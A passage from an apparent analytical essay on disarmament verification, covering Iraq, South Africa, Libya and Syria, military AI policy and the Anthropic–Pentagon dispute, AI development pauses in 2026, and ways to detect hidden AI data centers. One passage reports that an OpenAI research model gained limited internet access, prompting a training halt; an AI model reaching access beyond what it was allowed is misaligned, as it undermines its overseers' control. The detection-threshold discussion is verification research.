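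Inspectors established that Iraq had a program by accounting for the country's purchases, and Iraq admitted to it five weeks before the defector left. His defection then revealed the weapons, although some accounts give him all the credit. In the Soviet case, a defector had to come first because outsiders had no right to see purchasing records. The inspectors in Iraq had powers that no country would accept voluntarily. By late 1995 they were monitoring 79 sites for biological work alone, including breweries and dairies, and had made more than 150 visits in six months.

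Even so, the inspectors never learned about secret laboratories in Baghdad, where Iraq's intelligence service tested poisons on human beings until the mid-1990s, probably for assassinations. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that these laboratories were making weapons for the army.

### Why nobody believed Iraq

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq abandoned its biological program in late 1995, when the economy was at its weakest and another discovery might have ruined its chances of getting UN sanctions lifted. In 1996 the UN supervised the destruction of the main biological plant. Iraq had made no chemical munitions since 1991. So by the end of 1996 it had largely done what the Security Council wanted, but its reputation for honesty was at its lowest.

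The inspectors could not certify that the weapons were gone because they could not account for all of them. Arms Control Today reported that Iraq said it had used, lost or destroyed thousands of chemical warheads but gave no proof. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. They then found no stockpiles, but the invasion began less than four months after their return.

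A clean search can do little to clear a government with such a history, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If an official thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Iraq is hiding weapons, and a search that would find them half the time finds nothing, the official's estimate falls only to 67 percent. Four such searches would bring it down to 20 percent, but only if each had an independent chance of finding the weapons. If the weapons were somewhere inspectors would never look, the fourth search would be no more informative than the first.

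Iraq's decision to let inspectors return in 2002 was also evidence that it had no large stockpiles. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, called it a "key indicator" of this, according to PBS (2004). A state hiding weapons would risk exposure by admitting inspectors. But the decision was weaker evidence at the time than it looks now, because Iraq had also admitted inspectors in 1991, when it was cheating, and in 2002 an American army was gathering nearby.

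Saddam told his American questioner that he had been deliberately ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran, according to the Acronym Institute's report of Duelfer's testimony. He wanted Iran to think he might have the weapons and the United States to think he did not, but proving to the UN that he had none would also have proved it to Iran. The bluff made sense only if he thought an American invasion unlikely. His vice president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, who dealt with the inspectors, said, "I couldn't convince Saddam that an attack was coming", and admitted that he had not tried very hard. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, other officials describe contradicting Saddam as close to suicidal.

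Saddam's bluff toward Iran probably explains only part of the doubt about Iraq's weapons. He gave this explanation as a prisoner, when it let him present a disaster as a strategy. Iraq's official position was that it had no such weapons, and the Survey Group found that his main goal was to end sanctions, which the doubt was prolonging. Even if he had not wanted to deceive Iran, he would have had trouble proving that the weapons were gone, because the necessary records did not exist.

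The secrecy also misled Iraqis. RFE/RL reported that many senior officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had the weapons. A foreign intelligence agency that recruited or overheard one of them could have received an honest but wrong report. Other evidence was unreliable. Before the war, American officials believed that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, but the Survey Group later had severe doubts about the source of this claim. It concluded that two captured trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

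Iraq eventually declared 157 biological bombs. After the invasion, the Survey Group could go anywhere and question anyone, but it could establish the destruction of only about 132. If an occupying power could not trace the other 25 or so, inspectors were unlikely to have done so while Saddam was in power. Once a state has destroyed its records, it may be unable to give a full accounting even if it has become honest.

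It is also doubtful that Iraq had given up the weapons for good. The Survey Group thought Saddam intended to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan and inferred this largely from what his lieutenants understood him to want. If the group was right, Iraq's disarmament was closer to an enforced moratorium. American officials were right to distrust his intentions, but they went to war mainly over weapons they wrongly believed he had.

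### South Africa

South Africa's secret program, Project Coast, began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, a young military doctor. The official reason was defense. South African troops were fighting in Angola, where the army had reports that Cuban and Angolan forces might use chemical weapons. But the program also made poisons for killing opponents of apartheid, as its scientists told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998. Front companies hid the program from foreigners and from most of the government.

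President F. W. de Klerk stopped the lethal work in 1990 and closed the program in 1993, as the country prepared for majority rule. By then the war in Angola was over, the government was negotiating with the people the program had targeted, and South Africa wanted to end its international isolation. It signed the CWC in January 1993. Less admirably, white leaders also did not want their successors to inherit the program.

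No foreign inspectors watched the closure. The military said it had dumped its stocks at sea. In 1994 the American and British governments privately protested that they did not know what had happened to the records and the scientists. Nelson Mandela's government later rehired Basson, partly to watch him. When police arrested him on drug charges in 1997, they found trunks of project documents that he was supposed to have given up. A court acquitted him of all charges in 2002.

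The same government did much better at accounting for its nuclear weapons. It dismantled six of them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After de Klerk revealed this in 1993, international inspectors could check how much uranium the country had made, because uranium can be weighed and South Africa had kept production records. Project Coast had neither advantage, and its managers had good reason to fear prosecution if they told the truth.

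### Libya

Muammar Qaddafi's Libya built a mustard gas plant in the 1980s. On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programs. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, declared about 25 tons of mustard agent and crushed more than 3,000 empty bombs while inspectors watched.

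The talks began as American troops prepared to invade Iraq, and supporters of the war credited it with frightening Qaddafi. Fear may well have hurried him, but Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years. In secret talks with American officials in 1999, it had raised the possibility of giving up its chemical weapons. The weapons had brought Qaddafi little, and he valued trade and diplomatic recognition more than an aging stock of gas, which made a bargain possible.

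Qaddafi's cooperation made his disarmament look like a model, and most of it was real. In 2011, rebels with NATO air support overthrew him, and the new authorities reported several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, and Libya had destroyed the munitions by early 2014. Nobody has established whether Qaddafi kept them as insurance, but they were far too few to have saved him. A state that disarms in return for better relations has to consider how long they will last, and North Korean officials have since cited Qaddafi's fate as a reason not to give up nuclear weapons.

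### Syria

Syria built its chemical arsenal mainly to deter Israel, which had defeated it in several wars and was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. During the civil war, the government used the arsenal on Syrians. A sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013 killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia helped arrange an alternative, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September.

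Under the agreement, ships carried Syria's declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed all of them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of 27 production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But Syria's declaration had gaps from the beginning. Inspectors have raised 26 problems with it since 2014 and resolved only seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agent and munitions.

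Syrian forces also kept using gas. The Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* recounts that they attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the treaty. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. The inspectors had done their job by reporting that the declaration was incomplete, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and no government was willing to do much more.

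Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors let the OPCW's inspectors in. The OPCW has information on more than 100 sites that may have been involved in the chemical weapons program, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 sites and received dozens of boxes of documents. That month they found undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that they found more than 70 of these munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin.

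In August the inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction they had verified there since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026), so destroying them dealt with only a small part of the problem. By September the new authorities had also declared another production facility and were holding 18 suspects. In early November a team identified what it believed was more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

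A cooperative government does not guarantee a complete account either. In January 2026 the OPCW learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Fighting in the region then drove the inspectors out of the country for several weeks.

Iraq in 2002 and Syria in 2016 looked similar on paper because both had declared weapons, destroyed many of them, and left gaps in their accounts that inspectors could not resolve. Iraq's gaps came mostly from lost records and old lies, while Syria's hid real weapons. Continuing deaths from gas in Syria, rather than anything in the accounts, were the best evidence for telling the two cases apart.

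### Why states adopt these weapons and drop them

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organized biological weapons programs since 1900, with a peak of ten at once in the late 1970s. Most programs had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. They explain adoption by how useful leaders think the weapon is, who inside the government is promoting it, and what threats the government faces at home and abroad. They give most weight to usefulness, and think so few states have wanted biological weapons mainly because the weapons are of little use to an army. They think stigma matters less, because states readily ban weapons they don't need.

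Iraq's experience supports the argument that a weapon's usefulness affects whether a ruler wants it. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved him, and he apparently hoped to have them again. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that he or his office discussed biological weapons after the mid-1990s. Both kinds were banned and endangered his campaign against sanctions, so he probably preferred chemical weapons because he thought they were more useful. Yet he had been ready to use biological weapons as a last resort in 1991, so a weapon with little battlefield value can still appeal to a ruler who expects to lose everything.

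Internal promoters also mattered. Cross and Carus name Basson among the scientific advisers who pushed for programs without a clear idea of their military purpose, and the Iraqi microbiologist and the chemical establishment of the 1980s fit this pattern. Much less is known about who promoted the weapons inside Libya and Syria. Promoters' influence does not explain why programs end, since Basson was still in charge of South Africa's program when de Klerk closed it.

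Regime security explains why these governments built weapons and why they gave them up. Apartheid South Africa wanted poisons to use against its opponents, and Assad used gas against rebels. Saddam, Qaddafi and Assad all gave up weapons when keeping them had become more dangerous to their rule than losing them. In the two-state model, outsiders had raised *c*, the cost of a program, through sanctions or the threat of bombing. A ruler who disarms for this reason still wants the weapons, so he will keep some if he thinks he can get away with it, as Assad did and Qaddafi may have.

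Cross and Carus mention diplomatic pressure and exposure only as two among many influences on a government's intentions. Yet pressure best explains when Iraq, Libya and Syria gave up weapons. Their account is therefore better at explaining why few states start biological programs than why these three stopped, though Libya and Syria gave up mainly chemical weapons, which Cross and Carus were not writing about.

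Stigma also mattered more than they suggest, but it influenced other governments rather than the rulers who had the weapons. Assad's forces killed far more people with ordinary bombs and bullets than with gas, but the United States threatened strikes over the gas, which made it a liability for him.

None of the four states stopped because a rival had stopped. Iran was still Saddam's main enemy, and Israel kept whatever weapons had worried Syria. Fear of a rival helps explain why Iraq and Syria built their weapons, as the race argument would predict, but their rivals' behavior had little to do with why they gave them up.

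Cross and Carus also think it highly unlikely that new biology, including biology assisted by AI, will restart competition between states. The number of suspected programs has fallen even though biology has advanced enormously, so capability alone evidently does not make states want a weapon. Arms races have usually involved weapons that rivals can see and count, like battleships, whereas nobody can tell whether one secret biological program has caught up with another. Russia's accusations against the United States are not known to have led any country to start a program.

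The weak point in Cross and Carus's argument is the count of known programs. They acknowledge that intelligence services are largely incapable of detecting a small covert program, so the record low may partly reflect programs that have gone undetected. They also treat the Soviet program as an anomaly, but the promise of new biology helped persuade Soviet leaders to support it. If states have held back because the weapons had limited usefulness, a technology that made them more useful would weaken that restraint. Cross and Carus answer that recent advances have not done so, and that the biggest obstacles lie in testing and organization rather than design. That judgment is about the technology of 2025, and it could stop being true without any government announcing a change of policy.

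They are more persuasive about a mistake analysts make. Because intentions are hard to observe, analysts who find evidence that a program once existed often assume that it continued. That assumption was wrong about Iraq in 2003, though a similar suspicion about Syria turned out to be right.

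## Restraint and competition in military AI, 2017 to 2026

No major military power has renounced an AI capability it considers useful. Governments have promised to keep people in charge of certain decisions and have spent a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The few outright refusals have come from companies, and the Pentagon has so far found other companies to do the work.

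### American rules on autonomous weapons

In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), regulates these weapons instead of banning them. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Cyber weapons are exempt, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports.

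It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no program had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or officials had waived the requirement, which they can do "in cases of urgent military need". After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons they were reviewing, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the defense secretary to report and explain any waiver to its defense committees within 30 days, so legislators may know more than the public does.

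On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients that the new version could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

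Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would protect American troops and allies from the risks of a "compressed" rewrite (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, but in early December the January 2023 text still appeared to be the latest that the Pentagon had published.

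Meanwhile the Pentagon was reorganizing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) set 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations. Creating such a command requires legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

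The directive also leaves out much of what armies now do with AI. It separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has chosen. Software that sorts intelligence and recommends a thousand targets is not an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each one. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole process of finding and attacking a target as a weapon system, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks updating the existing definitions would be enough. Tan also discusses the V2U, a Russian munition that reportedly finds its own targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition.

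### China and the nuclear statement

In April 2018 China told a UN meeting in Geneva that it favored a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not offer to stop developing them. Its working paper that year defined these weapons so narrowly that few generals would want one. To qualify, a weapon had to operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn on its own in ways that went beyond human expectations. In a 2022 paper China called weapons of this kind unacceptable and treated other autonomous weapons as acceptable if people kept control of them.

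This position proves little by the standard of costly signals, because a state that planned to build large numbers of autonomous drones could take it as easily as one that did not.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed on its own to keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and American officials urged China and Russia to do the same. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep this control. This is the best example of a one-sided pledge about military AI that another country reciprocated.

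Neither country gave up much. The statement is not a treaty and provides no verification, and it leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and war planning, where a mistaken assessment could still mislead the person who makes the decision. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep that decision for themselves, though a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may be tempted to automate it to make retaliation certain. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that purpose, but even that system apparently kept human officers involved. In the two-state model, *v*, the advantage of being the only state with the weapon, is close to zero for most governments when the weapon is an automated launch decision, so they can give it up whatever their rivals do.

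### The talks in Geneva

A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

In November 2026 its review conference considered whether to start negotiating a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states in favor. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November the delegates gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", but put off deciding whether it will be binding.

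Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a press release reprinted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Swiss and Red Cross reactions are both reasonable. A review conference had never before given the experts a mandate to draft a text that might turn out to be binding, but the two countries that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 can do the same in 2028.

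The dispute is partly about whether the law of war is enough. It already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and Russia takes this to mean that autonomous weapons need no rules of their own. Most governments at the conference replied that those laws were written for people, not for machines that choose targets. Governments also disagree about wording. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, while NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The NATO wording, like the American wording, leaves more to the commander.

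Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts states that are merely open to negotiating as supporters. The 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere without the large powers, as governments did for landmines in 1997. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

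Nixon gave up biological weapons first and so prepared the way for a treaty, but no large power has done the same with autonomous weapons. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration of principles, and the United States and China did not, Reuters reported. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments there faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they wanted responsible limits but feared limiting only themselves.

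### Google leaves Project Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a small Pentagon team that used AI to find objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. In the spring of 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter arguing that the company "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

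Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir, an American company that makes data software for governments, had taken over the work. Other technology companies also contributed. Maven grew from a tool for analyzing video into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose targets. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract for it worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's departure may have delayed the project in 2018 and 2019, but it did not stop the Pentagon from getting the system it wanted.

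Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In a company blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". That July the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

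The employees got Google to change what it did for several years. But the change depended on a promise that Google's managers could withdraw. Meanwhile, its competitors showed that the work was profitable and that the Pentagon would buy it from other companies.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, willingly supplied the military but objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the measures that followed as unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology company.

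In February the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. If the company did not agree, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense, or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that Anthropic endangered it.

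Amodei refused on 26 February. In his public statement he wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable. His position on these weapons was closer to a moratorium than a renunciation. He objected more fundamentally to mass domestic surveillance, which he considered incompatible with democratic values.

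The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Elected leaders and the officers under them, not software companies, answer for how the country fights, and a commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask a supplier what its terms permit. NSPM-11 later made this a general rule by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describe this as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum only "pays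 lip service" to civil liberties.

A supplier can decline to sell something without taking command of anything, which weakens the Pentagon's argument. The Pentagon could have bought from another company. Instead Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems.

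Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, and in August the court found it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

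The Pentagon looked for other suppliers before the courts had ruled. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. By May the Pentagon had also announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Amazon covering its classified networks.

OpenAI said that its contract protected much the same limits as Anthropic's, including a ban on using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review, so a limit based on it allows them too. OpenAI also said that the contract held the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, even if officials later loosened them. That protection could matter once the Pentagon publishes its new directive, but outsiders cannot easily check how it works in practice.

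### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly still ran Claude. If so, the military entered a major war relying on a product the president had just told it to abandon. It could not replace the model overnight and evidently did not want to fight without one.

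One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The deaths and the wide use of Maven in the campaign are well established, but Maven's role in this strike is not. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026).

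These accounts may be compatible. Software can process an old record correctly and still put a school on a target list, and an officer who has to approve hundreds of targets a day may not notice. In that case a person would have made the final decision, as the rules require, without much chance of catching the mistake.

The number of targets does not show how useful Maven was, because nobody knows how many targets American forces would have struck without it or how much those strikes achieved. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) provides better evidence from an exercise. It found that an American army corps using Maven could match the targeting work of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people, instead of the more than 2,000 needed then. NATO bought a version of the system in 2025, and no government has offered to give it up. Armies clearly believe it saves a great deal of labor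 and time. The Joint Chiefs had no comparable evidence in 1969 that biological weapons were useful.

### Why a supplier's refusal is weaker than a state's renunciation

When Nixon renounced biological weapons, the US government stopped being a customer for them, so no American laboratory could have kept the program going by offering to do the work for less money. Google and Anthropic each removed only one supplier of military AI, and the government still wanted to buy it.

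A single company's refusal to do military work may achieve little. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that four companies can do a job and each has an even chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If one refuses, the military goes without only if the other three also refuse, which has a one in eight chance of happening. If the first refusal raises each of the other companies' chances of refusing to 80 percent, the chance that all three refuse rises to about one in two. A company's refusal therefore matters mainly through its effect on other companies, unless it is the only one that can do the work.

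Competition usually works against restraint, since every refusal leaves more money for the companies that accept. NSPM-11 strengthens this effect by ordering agencies to prepare to bring in advanced models from several suppliers, and it criticizes earlier administrations for depending on single ones. A government that follows this policy will find each later refusal easier to ignore.

Still, refusals have some effect. Replacing Claude on classified networks took time, and replacing a more specialized product will take longer. The dispute also made little-read contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons a subject of public argument, and it may have helped Kelly's provision in the Senate. A law of that kind would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. But a refusal does not reassure a rival state. A Chinese official who watched the American government punish one supplier and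 hire several others would have no reason to lower his estimate of *p*, the chance that the United States is building the weapons.

### How people used the race argument

The race argument accompanied most decisions to expand military AI or loosen limits on it. NSPM-11 justifies speed partly by claiming that competitors have kept developing military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Google's 2025 blog post also argues from global competition. Neither document separates the three claims in the argument. Both take a rival's progress for granted and quickly conclude that America, or democracies in general, should lead. The public part of NSPM-11 does not estimate how much the United States would be harmed by lacking any particular system.

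That harm probably varies greatly between systems. An army without software like Maven might need many more analysts and still react more slowly than its enemy. An army that declined to let a model choose human targets on its own might lose little, or even gain, if the model often chose wrongly.

Anthropic used the race argument too, so both sides of the dispute believed there was a race. Amodei opened his February statement by saying that he believed in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He accepted that rivals would build military AI and that going without it would be dangerous. He disputed only the third claim, that building it makes the outcome better, and only for weapons too unreliable to trust.

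### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI developers also began to hold back their own work on general-purpose models. Militaries now buy these models, and NSPM-11 calls for the government to get the most advanced ones "without delay".

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The September pause was for repairs after an accident. It did not depend on what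 competitors did, and it ended once OpenAI was satisfied with the repairs.

Anthropic slowed its work without an accident prompting it to. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Smaller research projects would continue. The company also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI.

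The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. The estimate comes from a model and could be far off, but one would expect the postponement to be much shorter than the delay when the company continues its other research and its competitors do not stop.

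The forecast is a strong objection to the hope that one company could slow the whole field, but a weaker one to Amodei's stated purpose. Six weeks of security work could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic's staff accomplish by January, which the forecast does not measure.

Supporters of a slowdown mostly want governments to apply it to everyone. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants a law that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported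 in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would be using regulation to protect their position. The charge has some merit, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to start by postponing its own next model.

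On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no one pass a limit before proving that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They were offering to stop jointly with other developers, whereas Anthropic had already stopped alone for a few weeks.

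Anthropic's delay resembles the small first steps that Charles Osgood proposed. Like them, it came with a call for others to follow, and it is just as weak a signal. Even a longer delay would not have restrained the Pentagon, which had already turned to Anthropic's competitors.

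## What could be checked about a rival's military AI

Suppose a government gave up one military use of AI by promising never to let software choose human targets. Its rivals would want evidence that it was keeping the promise. Outsiders could look for evidence in data centers and their chips, large training runs, finished models, the software inside weapons, and the rules for human approval. Data centers are the easiest of these to observe, but seeing one reveals little about whether the government is keeping this promise.

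Inspectors of older weapons could often measure something physical. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

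### Chips and data centers

AI chips give off a lot of heat, and satellite images can show the equipment that removes it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how large a site must be for its cooling equipment to reveal it. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

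The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data center above that size in its sample but missed the only four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

Business records can fill some of the gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centers for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

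Hiding the larger of these sites would be hard. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers putting 100,000 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Construction would also require specialized shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which outsiders can track. Teague et al. think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

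Electricity use is another clue. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which should show up on a power grid. But some naval reactors produce that much, so a military could generate its own. They also estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, a site that needs 10 megawatts today would need only about 1 megawatt for the same work in five years, well below the size that satellites reliably find.

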